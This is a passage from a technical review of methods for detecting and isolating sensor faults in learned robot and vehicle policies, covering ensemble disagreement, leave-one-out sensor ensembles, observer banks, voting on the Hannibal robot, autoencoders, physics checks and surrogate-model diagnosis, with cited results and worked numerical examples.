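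An alarm can also be used to predict task failure rather than sensor faults. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, the source of the disagreement score, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) tested the score for this purpose in simulation and on a real arm. With two members, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures the alarm catches and the share of successful runs it does not flag) was 79% on LIBERO-Plus and 73% on the real arm. The real arm's sensors were healthy, and the unfamiliar conditions were extra objects such as fruit or a pan.

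Averaged over all the environments, the disagreement alarm did not go off in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% and 54% for two detectors that looked only for unusual observations. Harmless changes were therefore less likely to trigger the disagreement alarm. However, its average balanced accuracy of 72% implies that it caught only about 63% of the failures.

A test on recorded driving data shows what can happen in the missed cases. Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021), in *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, trained five networks to predict the paths of other cars. They then corrupted the input positions with Gaussian noise with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The noise is mostly a constant bias because its mean is much larger than its standard deviation.

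The ensemble was 82% accurate at identifying bad predictions. Switching to a classical planner whenever the members disagreed reduced the average prediction error from 7.09 to 2.27 metres, but using the planner all the time would have reduced it to 1.04 metres. Sun and colleagues found that the members often agreed on wrong predictions, possibly because the training algorithm led them to similar solutions.

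### How reliable disagreement is on unfamiliar data

Larger experiments with image networks support both sides. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), blurring medical scans raised disagreement among three networks by about 31%, several times the change in a single network's confidence score. The blur reduced accuracy only slightly, so disagreement rose even when the damage was mild.

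*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared a deep ensemble with a single network, Monte Carlo dropout and BatchEnsemble, which needs fewer resources than a deep ensemble because its members share most of their weights. The deep ensemble gave the best results but was badly overconfident on corrupted images. Its accuracy fell from 95.2% on ordinary images to 57.5% on heavily corrupted ones, and the average gap between its confidence and accuracy grew from 0.7 to 20.6 percentage points. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024) reviews earlier benchmarks and describes an even worse case, in which the networks became more confident as the corruption increased, although the ensemble did slightly better than the other methods.

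Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, question whether disagreement between ensemble members adds any information. They tested thirteen ensembles of five image classifiers. Members disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but the difference almost disappeared when they compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the individual members were equally uncertain. A larger single network provided benefits similar to an ensemble's.

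This is compatible with the medical result, because one signal can rise by a larger percentage than another and still identify mostly the same bad inputs. The experiments used image classifiers, so networks that estimate body velocity may behave differently. Still, the experiments give an engineer good reason to test whether one network's own variance finds the same faults before using five networks.

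How well ensemble disagreement predicts failure on robots also depends on whether it has to distinguish between tasks or between starting positions within a task. When Keller and colleagues compared whole tasks, higher disagreement went with lower success, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The number of training demonstrations for each task gave a stronger correlation, 0.82. Disagreement mostly showed which tasks were missing from the training data. Within a single task, it was barely better than chance at predicting which starting positions would lead to failure, with an AUROC of 0.55.

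### Making the members more different

Different starting weights do not always make ensemble members varied enough, but some other ways of adding variety make the members worse. Bagging, a standard method, trains each network on examples drawn at random with replacement, so each sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this reduced performance, so they trained every member on all the data.

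*Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025) saves training time by creating members from one trained network through added noise. Its members disagreed slightly more than those of a snapshot ensemble, which consists of copies of one network saved at different stages of training. Members can also have different architectures, but Abe and colleagues found that such ensembles also had no advantage over a single larger network.

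To detect a fault, the members' estimates need to differ when sensors contradict each other. An engineer could train the members to match the true value on healthy readings and reward them for giving different estimates when one reading has an artificial bias. In the example with two inputs, this would push the gyroscope weights further apart than 0.3 and 0.7. Some members would then depend heavily on one sensor, so the ensemble's average may be a safer input for the policy than any single member's estimate.

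Shared errors also need to be measured separately. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) uses average wrong agreement, the share of pairwise comparisons in which both members give the same wrong answer. Five members form 10 pairs, so three images provide 30 comparisons. If 12 of them are wrong agreements, the score is 0.4. For a velocity estimator, which outputs numbers rather than categories, one can inject faults and divide the standard deviation of the members' estimates by the error of their average. The first gyroscope example would score about 0.03, meaning that the members' disagreement greatly understates the error.

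### Finding the sensor by masking

High disagreement among the members indicates an unusual observation but does not identify the sensor responsible. One way to find it is to hide each sensor in turn, rerun all the members and see which one's removal reduces disagreement the most.

This method can pick the wrong sensor because of the substitute value. Suppose the robot in the two-input example turns at −0.5 rad/s, so r is −0.5 and the biased gyroscope reads −0.2. The members' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.042. Replacing the gyroscope reading with zero raises it to 0.071, while replacing the healthy value r with zero lowers it to 0.028. The method would therefore attribute the fault to the legs instead of the gyroscope.

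Training the members with masking and flags removes this error but still doesn't show which input is faulty. Each member learns to use whichever input remains, so hiding either one brings the disagreement to zero. As with duplicate gyroscopes, adding a third independent source of the yaw rate would solve this problem, because the disagreement would disappear only when the faulty source was hidden.

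Masking inputs one at a time takes many network calls. Ziegler and colleagues divide the inputs of their walking policy into 34 units: the gyroscope, the gravity vector, twelve joint angles, twelve joint velocities, four foot contacts and four contact ages. Masking each unit once with five ensemble members would take 170 calls in addition to the original five. Running these one after another at every step of a 50 Hz controller would add 8,500 calls per second. Running them only after an alarm and spreading them over ten steps reduces the load to 17 extra calls per step but delays the diagnosis by 0.2 seconds.

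Grouping inputs that come from the same physical sensor reduces the number of calls and makes the test more accurate. If one encoder supplies both the angle and the velocity of a joint, hiding only the angle leaves part of the fault in place. Grouping these pairs, and each contact with its age, leaves 18 units and 90 calls. Two simultaneous faults are harder to find, since hiding either sensor alone may barely reduce the disagreement. Testing all 153 pairs of units would take 765 calls.

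### What extra members cost

*Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) notes that computation and memory grow in proportion to the number of members, and reports that five members already bring a clear improvement while more than ten add little. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026) found that combining the actions of about ten policies worked best for simulated robot arms whose policies ran at 50 Hz. On a vial-insertion task, fifteen policies did significantly worse than ten.

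The measured disagreement also fluctuates in a small ensemble, which makes the alarm unsteady. If the members' outputs have a Gaussian distribution, the standard deviation of the measured disagreement is about 70% of the true disagreement with five members and 47% with ten. Averaging over several time steps can reduce these fluctuations but delays the alarm.

An ensemble of typical walking policies takes little memory. A network with 300 inputs, hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, and twelve outputs has about 111,000 weights, so five copies take roughly 2 megabytes at four bytes per weight. SmolVLA has 550 million parameters, so five copies take about 5.5 gigabytes even at two bytes per parameter. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that resource demands often restrict deep ensembles to moderate-sized networks trained from scratch.

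Römer and colleagues reduce the training needed by fine-tuning one pretrained policy several times, with the data in a different order each time. The ensemble members may therefore share errors from their common pretraining. In the real-arm tests, the alarm added time to each prediction. The policy alone takes about 170 milliseconds per prediction, judging from the reported slowdowns.

| Networks compared | Balanced accuracy | Added time |
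|---|---|---|
| Four fine-tuned policies | 78% | 251 ms |
| Two fine-tuned policies | 73% | 89 ms |
| Two fine-tuned policies, reduced calculation | 70% | 32 ms |
| One policy and a copy with randomly altered weights | 68% | 29 ms |

None of these works measures how fast five separate networks run on a robot's own computer. The closest figure comes from Lee and colleagues, whose car used a GeForce GTX 1050 graphics processor to run ten dropout samples of each of its three networks at 20 Hz, or 30 network runs every 50 milliseconds. Two of the networks processed images and had about 30 million parameters each. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) combines an ensemble with dropout to predict where a robot's feet will land. It takes 20 dropout samples from each of three networks, so each estimate requires 60 runs.

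## Ensembles whose members read different sensors

Networks that all read the same biased gyroscope can all give the same wrong answer. If each member of an ensemble reads a different set of sensors, the bias affects only some members, and the pattern of their answers can show which sensor is faulty.

### Reading one sensor or leaving one out

Suppose sensors A, B and C all measure a quantity whose true value is 1.0. A and B read 1.0, but C is biased and reads 1.6. An engineer can give each ensemble member a single sensor, or give each member a different pair of sensors to average.

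| Sensor | Member that reads only this sensor | Member that leaves this sensor out |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| C (faulty) | 1.6 | 1.0 |

In both designs, one answer differs from the other two and identifies C as the faulty sensor. With one-sensor members, that answer is wrong and the robot should discard it, but with leave-one-out members it is the only correct one, because its member never received C's bad reading.

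The leave-one-out answers are only 0.3 apart, compared with 0.6 for the one-sensor answers, but the design is just as sensitive. The difference between two leave-one-out answers is exactly half the difference between the two sensors they omit, so the noise is also halved and the alarm threshold has to be half as large.

The choice between one-sensor and leave-one-out members depends mainly on what each sensor can measure alone. A single joint encoder cannot give a walking robot's speed, so a member that reads only that encoder would be useless. A member that omits one leg's encoders can still estimate the speed from another leg on the ground. Leave-one-out members therefore suit legged robots better, although they also fail when the omitted leg is the only one touching the ground.

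Trained networks sometimes weight their sensors unequally, which can keep the ensemble from identifying the faulty one. Suppose C is so noisy that the members ignore it whenever they also have A or B. If the true value is 1.0 but B reads 1.6, the member without A outputs 1.6, the member without B outputs 1.0 and the member without C outputs 1.3. No output stands out, and the three would be the same if the true value were 1.6 and A were wrong. Only C could distinguish the two cases, so the ensemble needs another member that reads C alone.

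### Why two sensors are not enough

If two sensors measure the same joint position and one reads 1.0 while the other reads 1.6, at least one is wrong, but the difference does not show which. Leave-one-out members do not help, because each one reads only the remaining sensor. Other knowledge can sometimes identify the faulty sensor, for example when one reading is outside the joint's physical range.

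A third sensor no longer helps if two of the three share a fault. If A is correct at 1.0 while B and C both read 1.6, a majority vote wrongly identifies A as faulty. The leave-one-out members give 1.6, 1.3 and 1.3, and because the one that differs is the one without A, they lead to the same wrong diagnosis. Discarding A then makes the estimate worse, moving the average from 1.4 to 1.6.

If B and C fail in different ways, and read 1.6 and 0.7, all three sensors disagree. The robot then detects a fault but cannot tell which sensors are faulty. If all three have the same bias, they agree and the robot raises no alarm. A robot needs five sensors to outvote any two faulty ones, including two with the same error.

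### Banks of observers and filters

In control engineering, an observer is a model, such as a Kalman filter, that runs alongside a machine and estimates its state from sensor readings. According to *Improved sensor fault detection isolation and mitigation using multiple observers approach* (2017), one observer is enough to detect a fault, but finding which sensor is faulty usually takes several. In the dedicated observer scheme, which Clark proposed in 1978, each observer reads only one sensor. The scheme assumes that any one sensor's readings over time are enough to work out the machine's whole state.

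*A Data-driven Approach to Actuator and Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Estimation* (2016) describes the opposite arrangement, in which each filter is insensitive to one fault and sensitive to all the others. When a fault occurs, every filter raises an alarm except the one insensitive to it. In the example with C faulty, the filter without C compares A with B and finds no difference, while the other two find a difference of 0.6, which identifies C as the faulty sensor. The paper's method cannot handle an actuator fault and a sensor fault at the same time. Kobayashi and Simon (2004), in *Evaluation of an Enhanced Bank of Kalman Filters*, developed a bank of this general kind to detect and isolate faulty sensors in aircraft engines during flight.

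The interacting multiple model filter uses probabilities instead of a vote. It runs several Kalman filters in parallel, one for each hypothesis about the machine. After every reading, it raises the probability of the hypotheses whose filters predicted it well.

Suppose the other sensors predict 1.0 and C reads 1.6. C's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 when it is healthy and 1.0 when it is faulty, so a reading of 1.6 is about 15 times as likely from a faulty sensor. The filter would raise the probability of a fault from 1% to 13% after one such reading, 70% after two and 97% after three. A fault therefore remains unlikely after a single spike but becomes very likely if the error lasts three steps. This calculation assumes that successive errors are independent and that the sensor's condition does not change between readings.

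Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Interacting Multiple Model Proprioceptive Odometry for Legged Robots*, note that researchers have rarely used the method to estimate a legged robot's motion from proprioception. Their estimator runs two filters, one for feet that roll on the ground and one for feet that slip. It does not include hypotheses about sensor faults, which would take many more filters. A walking policy with 18 separate groups of sensor inputs would need 19 filters, one for the healthy case and one for each single fault. Adding every pair of faults would bring the number to 172.

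### Voting on a six-legged robot

*Failure Recognition and Fault Tolerance of an Autonomous Robot* (Ferrell, 1994) used voting on Hannibal, a six-legged robot. Ferrell, now known as Cynthia Breazeal, wrote the fault-handling software by hand and tested it on the real robot.

Hannibal was too small to carry duplicates of every sensor, so Breazeal used different sensors that respond to the same event. When a foot lands, the ankle sensor detects that the foot has been pushed in, a strain gauge measures the load on the leg, and the shoulder's angle sensor shows that the leg has stopped moving down. Since these sensors measure different quantities, the software first translated each reading into a stage of the step (start, middle, end, or an exception such as stepping into a hole). It then chose the stage by majority vote.

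Another check tested each sensor separately for whether the stages came in a plausible order and at plausible times. Agreement with the other sensors was still necessary because a broken sensor can produce a plausible sequence, for instance by showing firm ground while the foot is in a hole.

The software kept a score for each sensor, called its pain level. Every failed check raised the score and every passed check lowered it. When the score passed a threshold, the software ignored the sensor and also removed its vote, so broken sensors could not outvote working ones. An occasional bad reading did not push the score past the threshold, and a repaired sensor regained its vote once its score had fallen.

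Breazeal cut sensor and motor wires on the left front leg, singly and in combination, and also shifted the sensors' calibration. The robot detected and compensated for these faults within two step cycles. She also tested how well the robot detected ground contact with four combinations of working sensors, and it succeeded in all 200 trials with each combination. The smallest combination used only the shoulder angle and the velocity derived from it. With fewer sensors, the robot took longer to confirm contact and walked more slowly.

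The timing check let Hannibal cope with fewer than three working sensors, which voting alone cannot do. The check relied on knowing the leg's programmed movements. A learned policy has no such program, so an engineer would first need to model the normal steps it produces.

### One neural observer for all sensors

Cao and colleagues tried to isolate faults with one neural observer instead of a bank of observers. They simulated ten coupled oscillators, with sensors on five of them. The sensor readings drove a linear system with 105 state variables, and a neural network converted those variables into an estimate of the states of all ten oscillators. They trained the network only on data from healthy sensors.

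A sensor's residual, the gap between its reading and the observer's prediction, triggers fault detection when it exceeds a calculated limit. A sudden fault makes the faulty sensor's residual jump, so Cao and colleagues identify the faulty sensor as the one whose residual changes faster than any did in healthy test runs from 100 starting points.

| Simulated fault | Detected | Isolated |
|---|---|---|
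| Sensor 4 fails completely and reads zero | Yes | Yes |
| Sensors 1 and 5 each gain a constant error, at different times | Yes | Yes |
| Sensor 2 gains an error that grows smoothly and levels off | Yes | No |
| Sensor 3 gains random noise that slowly becomes stronger | After a short delay | After a short delay |
| Sensor 3 gains an oscillating error that slowly becomes stronger | After a short delay | After a short delay |

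The observer gradually followed sensor 2's false readings, so the residuals shrank again. The smooth error never produced the jump that isolation requires. Each row describes a single demonstration, so the table does not show how often the method would work.

A bank of observers should handle a smooth fault better than a single observer does. Even if C drifts slowly from 1.0 to 1.6, the one-sensor members still end up 0.6 apart. The leave-one-out member without C never receives the drifting reading, so it cannot follow it. However, the bank needs the remaining sensors to provide enough information without C, which a single observer does not require.

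### Three networks that can each steer a car

Lee and colleagues used an ensemble whose members each read one sensor to keep a one-fifth-scale car on an oval track. One network steered from seven numbers based on GPS, including position, heading and speed. Another used the left camera, and a third used the right. All three learned to imitate an automatic controller, which used GPS to drive 100 laps in one direction.

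At every step, the car followed the average steering command of the network whose dropout samples had the lowest total variance.

With healthy sensors, each network could drive the car by itself until the battery ran out. Lee and colleagues corrupted each network's sensor with GPS jumps or grey bars after four normal laps. In all ten tests of each network, the car crashed soon after the corruption began.

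The ensemble drove three 17-lap runs without a failure. In each run, Lee and colleagues corrupted one or two sensors during six of the first 14 laps. The table shows how much of the time the car followed each network.

| Corrupted sensor | GPS network | Left camera network | Right camera network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 13.9% | 12.7% |
| GPS | 22.7% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| Left camera | 72.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
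| Both cameras | 83.6% | 8.1% | 8.3% |

When the GPS was corrupted, the car followed the GPS network less than a third as often. It still followed it sometimes, probably because the corruption came in frequent bursts and the GPS readings were correct in between. This would also explain why the car still followed the camera networks 16% of the time when both cameras were corrupted.

The GPS test is the most convincing of the three because the car had to replace the network that normally did most of the steering. In the camera tests, the GPS network could keep steering. Lee and colleagues never corrupted the GPS and a camera together, which would have left the car with one uncorrupted camera.

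The method does not compare the networks' steering commands. It can therefore miss a fault that such a comparison would expose. Suppose the GPS position is wrong by a metre but still lies on the track. The GPS network has seen similar positions in training, so its variance may stay low. Invented figures show the result:

| Network | Steering command | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | 0.30 | 0.01 |
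| Left camera | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Right camera | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The two camera networks give nearly the same command, so a vote would reject the GPS network's command. Selection by lowest variance would choose the GPS command and steer the car off its line. Lee and colleagues warn that a slight shift in GPS position can take a car across the centre of the road, but they tested only jumps that put the car outside the track.

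Comparing variances between different networks is also unreliable, because they can differ for reasons unrelated to the sensors' health. Lee and colleagues attribute the GPS network's low variance to its simpler input, and the left camera network's advantage over the right to a better view of the track's left edge. Suppose the left camera network normally has a variance of 0.02 and the right 0.05. A fault that doubles the left variance to 0.04 still leaves it lower, so the method would select the faulty camera. Dividing each variance by its usual value gives 2 for the left and 1 for the right, so the method would then select the right camera.

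Lee and colleagues considered averaging the networks' commands, giving more weight to networks with lower variance. They rejected this because two different commands can both be good. If one network steers left around an obstacle and another steers right with similar variance, the average command drives the car straight into the obstacle. Selecting one network's command avoids this, although the car may switch abruptly between commands. They leave safe switching to future work.

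The obstacle example is also a problem for voting on commands, because two healthy networks can steer to different sides of the obstacle, and their disagreement looks like a sensor fault. A physical quantity such as yaw rate has only one true value, so networks that estimate it should agree when their sensors are healthy. An ensemble meant to find the faulty sensor should therefore compare estimates of physical quantities where it can.

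### Choosing a policy by trial

A robot can also tolerate some faults without identifying the faulty sensor, by trying several policies and keeping the best. In *Open-Ended Diverse Solution Discovery with Regulated Behavior Patterns for Cross-Domain Adaptation*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained ten policies for this purpose with a method called Diversity in Regulation (DiR).

DiR trains the policies one after another and rewards each for acting differently from its predecessors. For every policy, another network learns to infer the policy's action from the states just before and after it, with some of the leg readings removed. A new policy then receives

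reward = task reward + α × average of −log p_i(action)

where p_i(action) is the probability that earlier policy i's network gives to the new policy's action, and α sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is large when the earlier policies would have been unlikely to take that action. Removing leg readings directs the variety towards leg movements. The two-legged Walker, for example, learned to hop on both feet in one policy and on one foot in another.

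After a fault, every policy runs for 20 episodes and the robot keeps the one with the highest average reward. Xu and colleagues tested this in simulation by replacing one leg's joint angles with zeros. The table compares DiR with ten ordinary policies that differ only in their random starting weights.

| Robot and affected leg | Reward, best of ten ordinary policies | Reward, best of ten DiR policies |
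|---|---|---|
| Ant, leg 1 | 1,882 | 2,210 |
| Ant, leg 2 | 1,471 | 1,295 |
| Ant, leg 3 | 1,899 | 1,976 |
| Ant, leg 4 | 1,916 | 2,502 |
| Walker, left leg | 2,566 | 2,646 |
| Walker, right leg | 2,842 | 2,718 |

DiR did better in four of the six tests. For Ant's second leg, it also did worse than two other methods designed to produce varied policies. Rewards varied by several hundred points between training runs, so only the gains for Ant's first and fourth legs look substantial.

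Xu and colleagues take the results as evidence that the policies rely on different readings. They did not measure this, and all ten policies receive the full observation. The bonus rewards policies for moving differently, and two policies could do that while depending on the same encoder. Removing one sensor at a time from each policy would test the claim. A more direct design would omit a different sensor from each policy's observation from the start of training.

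Trying ten policies for 20 episodes each takes 200 episodes, which are easy to run in a simulator but could make a real robot fall dozens of times. If a bank of estimators had already identified the faulty sensor, the robot could switch directly to a policy that does not use it.

### Faults with a common cause

All these designs work best when sensors fail independently. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1% chance of failing during a mission. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is about 0.03%. If the sensors also share a power supply that fails in 0.1% of missions and disables all three, the chance rises to about 0.13%, most of it due to the power supply.

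The parts or conditions that sensors share can defeat a vote in different ways:

| What the members share | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Low voltage shifts two sensors by the same amount | They outvote the third |
| Clock or trigger | Two cameras stop at the same moment | Both keep delivering old images that agree |
| Mounting | A knock turns the bracket that holds both cameras | Both networks steer with the same error |
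| Lighting | Low sun dazzles both cameras | Both networks fail together |
| Training data | No member has seen a wet track | All may be wrong although every sensor works |

Lee and colleagues' car had several of these weaknesses. One computer ran all three networks, the two cameras shared a trigger, and the networks had learned from the same controller on the same laps. If the GPS had been biased during those laps, the controller would have driven off its intended line, and all three networks could have learned the same mistake. Corrupting one sensor's data at a time would not reveal this shared mistake.

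Backups that use different hardware and software are less likely to fail together, as Lee and colleagues point out, but it is harder to decide which to trust. Even very different sensors can depend on the same part. When a shoulder motor failed on the robot Hannibal, the angle, force and ankle sensors of that leg all appeared broken, because none of them registered the expected movement. A failed leg processor also made every sensor it served appear broken. Ferrell therefore had the robot stop using a leg and change its gait whenever that leg's shoulder angle sensor appeared broken, whatever the cause.

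When designing a vote, it makes sense to count independent sources instead of sensors. A car with two cameras on one bracket and a GPS module has three sensors, but a bent bracket would affect both cameras, so for that fault they count as one source. The car could detect that the cameras and the GPS disagree, but not which is wrong.

An ensemble can detect an error shared by two cameras on a bent bracket if the car has another independent source of heading and one member omits both cameras. Suppose the GPS and a compass both give the car's heading as 10 degrees, while both cameras give 16. Any member that omits only one sensor still receives conflicting readings. The member without the cameras receives two readings that agree, which suggests that the bracket is at fault. However, a member without the GPS and the compass would also receive two readings that agree. The engineer therefore needs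 good reason to believe that the GPS and the compass will not develop the same error together.

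## Detectors that do not use an ensemble

Without an ensemble, a detector can compare a single model's prediction with the actual sensor reading. Other detectors check the policy's commands instead of the readings.

### Predicting each sensor's reading

One network can learn to predict every sensor's next reading from the recent readings of all the sensors. Training needs only recordings of healthy operation. Each sensor gets its own residual, so the network can in principle identify the faulty sensor.

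How well this works depends on which readings the network uses. Suppose a robot walks straight and its gyroscope suddenly gains a bias of 0.3 rad/s. A network that predicts each reading from the sensor's previous one has a residual of 0.3 for a single step, then predicts the biased value, and the residual returns to zero. A network that predicts the yaw rate from leg readings keeps a residual of 0.3 for as long as the bias lasts. Training on healthy data often teaches the network to rely on the previous reading, because readings change little within 20 milliseconds.

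Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that detectors that check one step at a time are weak at finding errors that persist over time, such as those from a smudge on a camera lens. They simulated noise in which each error is 0.95 times the previous one plus a new random term. The change from one error to the next is then typically a third as large as the errors themselves, whereas with independent noise it is 1.4 times as large, so a one-step detector gets a much weaker signal. Their detector, DEXTER, calculates statistics over a window of each sensor's readings, such as the number of peaks. It found these faults more reliably than PEDM, an ensemble that compares its one-step predictions with the next observation.

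When a detector predicts each sensor from the others, a faulty sensor can make a working one look equally faulty. Suppose A, B and C measure the same quantity, and the network predicts each from the average of the other two. If C gains an error of 0.6, its residual is 0.6 and those of A and B are −0.3, so C has the largest residual. But if the network has learned to predict A from C alone, A's residual is −0.6, as large as C's, and the detector cannot determine which of the two is faulty.

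Haldimann, Guerriero and colleagues call this effect smearing-out in *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019). They trained a recurrent network on recordings from eight sensors in a petrochemical plant and added constant offsets to imitate faults. In one example, a healthy sensor had the largest residual until the offset reached about 15% of the faulty sensor's average reading. Penalizing covariance between the predictions for different sensors during training lowered this threshold to about 5%, but also made the predictions less accurate. They therefore used one network trained without the penalty to detect faults and another trained with it to identify the faulty sensor.

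Several simultaneous faults are harder to isolate, because eight sensors have 255 possible combinations of faulty ones. Haldimann and colleagues avoid testing them all:

1. Take the sensor with the largest residual that has not yet been tested.
2. Replace its readings with the network's predictions, and estimate its offset as the average difference between the two.
3. Subtract the offset from the readings and recalculate the overall residual.
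4. Keep the sensor on the list of faulty ones if the overall residual falls and the detector raises no more alarms than before. Then test the next sensor.

This takes at most eight rounds. With two or three faulty sensors and offsets of 5 to 30%, the method scored 83.3%. The score is the number of correctly named sensors divided by the number that were either named or faulty, so naming B and C when A and B are faulty scores one third. With a single fault, choosing the sensor with the largest residual was right in 83 of 100 runs. One of the eight sensors varied so much that offsets in this range were undetectable, which limited both scores to 87.5%. The recordings also cannot be used to measure how a fault would change a robot's movement.

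### Reconstructing the readings

An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its inputs into a few numbers and reconstruct the inputs from those numbers. If it is trained on readings from healthy sensors, it should reconstruct similar readings well and unusual combinations badly, so a large reconstruction error can trigger an alarm. This method misses faults that leave the readings plausible, such as a bias that looks like a gentle turn.

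Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni (2026), in *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments*, tested this on recordings from a real Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. Each leg had its own autoencoder, which received the leg's position, its velocity and the currents of its two motors. The faults were missing legs, which change the readings far more than most sensor faults would. The alarm threshold was

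threshold = average training error + x × standard deviation of the training errors

Stewart-Height and colleagues chose x by trying different values and gave priority to catching damage. The autoencoders for the two front legs flagged 99.9% and 96.9% of the samples from damaged robots, but also 15.6% and 17.5% of the healthy samples. At 60 samples per second, each autoencoder would raise about ten false flags per second on a healthy robot, so a usable alarm would have to combine many samples. They don't report whether the left leg's autoencoder stays below its threshold when the right leg is missing, which would be necessary to identify the damaged leg.

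Separate reconstruction errors can also show which type of sensor is faulty. *Detect, Reject, Correct* (Lee, Tan and colleagues, 2020) used one for each type of sensor on a manipulation robot. Its model discards the corrupted type and compensates with the remaining sensors. However, an autoencoder that receives only one sensor's readings cannot detect a reading that is normal in itself but contradicts the other sensors.

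### Checking readings against physics

A physical model predicts sensor readings from equations. It can reveal a bias in the measured pitch rate, because the direction of gravity relative to the body would change if the robot were really tilting. Gravity cannot reveal a bias in the yaw rate, because turning about the vertical axis does not change that direction. While the feet stand still on the ground, the leg joint angles can reveal a yaw bias, because they would change if the body were really turning.

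Several equations that use different sensors can isolate a fault the way a bank of filters does, through the pattern of which equations no longer hold.

The method needs no recordings of faults, but it needs accurate equations, and it misses any fault smaller than the equations' normal error. Stewart-Height and colleagues chose an autoencoder partly because a sufficiently accurate model of a legged robot may not be available. The equations can also stop applying, for example when a robot drags its body over the ground, as the one studied by Turrisi and colleagues did. The residuals can then grow even though every sensor works.

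### Monitoring the policy's actions

Some policies for robot arms plan a sequence of actions, execute part of it and then plan again. For example, if a policy plans 16 actions and executes eight, the last eight actions of the old plan cover the same time steps as the first eight of the new one. Large differences between these two sets of actions suggest that the policy is behaving erratically.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) uses this idea in a monitor called Sentinel. Two different plans can both be good, so Sentinel samples many plans each time and measures how much the two distributions differ. It adds up these differences over the episode and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds the 95th percentile of the sums from successful runs.

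This check detected only 44% of the failures in which the policy consistently did the wrong thing. Sentinel adds a vision-language model that assesses from video whether the robot is making progress, and the two together detected 93%. On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable for a stalled task but far too slow to prevent a fall.

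The failures came from changes to the objects, such as their size or position, so the tests do not show how well Sentinel detects sensor faults. A constant sensor bias could shift every plan in the same way and leave consecutive plans consistent. Sentinel also does not identify the faulty sensor. A walking policy that outputs one action at a time has no overlapping plans to compare.

*ActProbe* (2026) avoids repeated sampling by using one plan per decision. It measures the plan's size and how much the plan differs from the previous one. On unfamiliar tasks, its AUROC for early detection was 9% higher than that of the monitors it was compared with.

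### A transparent copy of a walking policy

Ziegler and colleagues designed a detector that isolates the faulty sensor using only a policy's inputs and outputs. They fitted a simpler model, called a surrogate, to predict the twelve joint targets of a trained walking policy. The policy stays unchanged and still controls the robot.

The surrogate divides each joint target into a regular gait and a correction:

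target = gait(phase, speed) + correction

correction = baseline(phase, speed) + sum of the inputs' contributions

The phase is the robot's position in its gait cycle, which restarts when the front left foot lands. Each of the 57 inputs contributes its value multiplied by a weight that varies with phase and speed. Before it is limited to ±0.15, the correction is the sum of these contributions and the baseline, so an engineer can see how much each sensor contributes.

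Ziegler and colleagues fitted the surrogate to 64,000 pairs of inputs and actions from the policy. They added 32,000 pairs from runs in which the policy and the surrogate took turns controlling the robot, which gave a wider range of situations. They then used fault-free runs to calculate the average correction and contributions in each of 20 parts of the gait cycle.

The detector flags a joint's correction when it differs from the healthy average for that part of the cycle by more than two standard deviations. The score for sensor U is

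S_U = Σ_(t,j) flagged Σ_(i in U) (c_(i,t,j) − c̄_(i,j)) × sgn(r_(t,j) − r̄_j)

where r is the correction of joint j at time t, c is the contribution of input i, and the bars mark healthy averages for the same part of the cycle. The sign function gives +1 if the correction is too high and −1 if it is too low. A sensor's score therefore rises when its unusual contribution pushes the correction further from normal, and falls when it pushes the correction back. The detector blames the sensor with the highest score.

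In this invented example, a joint's correction is normally 0.02 but has risen to 0.08.

| Sensor | Normal contribution | Current contribution | Added to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyroscope | 0.01 | 0.06 | +0.05 |
| Knee encoder | 0.01 | 0.03 | +0.02 |
| Foot contact | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The gyroscope explains most of the change. The detector adds up such values over all flagged joints and moments.

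Once it has chosen a sensor, the system repairs the policy's input. If the sensor's readings normally vary strongly over the gait cycle, the system replaces them with the healthy average for the current phase. For most other sensors, it gradually estimates the bias and subtracts it. In one example with a 0.3-radian offset in a rear thigh encoder, this repair increased successful walks from 3 to 16 out of 16. On a real robot, the same offset would also reach the PD loop, where this repair does not correct it.

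### How well the diagnosis worked

The main tests used the same simulated Go2 that had failed to walk with a yaw gyroscope bias of 0.3 rad/s. The robot was commanded to walk at 0.5 m/s for 20 seconds. To test diagnosis, Ziegler and colleagues injected 37 faults one at a time, including offsets, stuck readings, drift, dropout and spikes, and pooled 16 runs of each. They then tested repair on 20 of the faults in 640 new episodes, half of which included a push. An episode counted as walking if the robot stayed up and its average velocity was within 0.125 m/s of the commanded velocity in both horizontal directions.

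| How the system chose the sensor to repair | Faults identified, of 37 | Walked, of 640 | Stayed up, of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 259 | 373 |
| Reading furthest from its healthy value | 8 | 248 | 361 |
| Boosted trees | 5 | 277 | 361 |
| Surrogate, during the same episode | – | 382 | 419 |
| Gradients of the policy | 33 | 408 | 455 |
| Surrogate, from earlier runs | 27 | 429 | 467 |
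| True faulty sensor given | 37 | 451 | 494 |

The surrogate's diagnoses from earlier runs gave most of the benefit of knowing which sensor was faulty. Choosing the sensor with the most unusual readings worked badly, probably because a fault changes how the robot moves, which makes the healthy sensors' readings unusual too.

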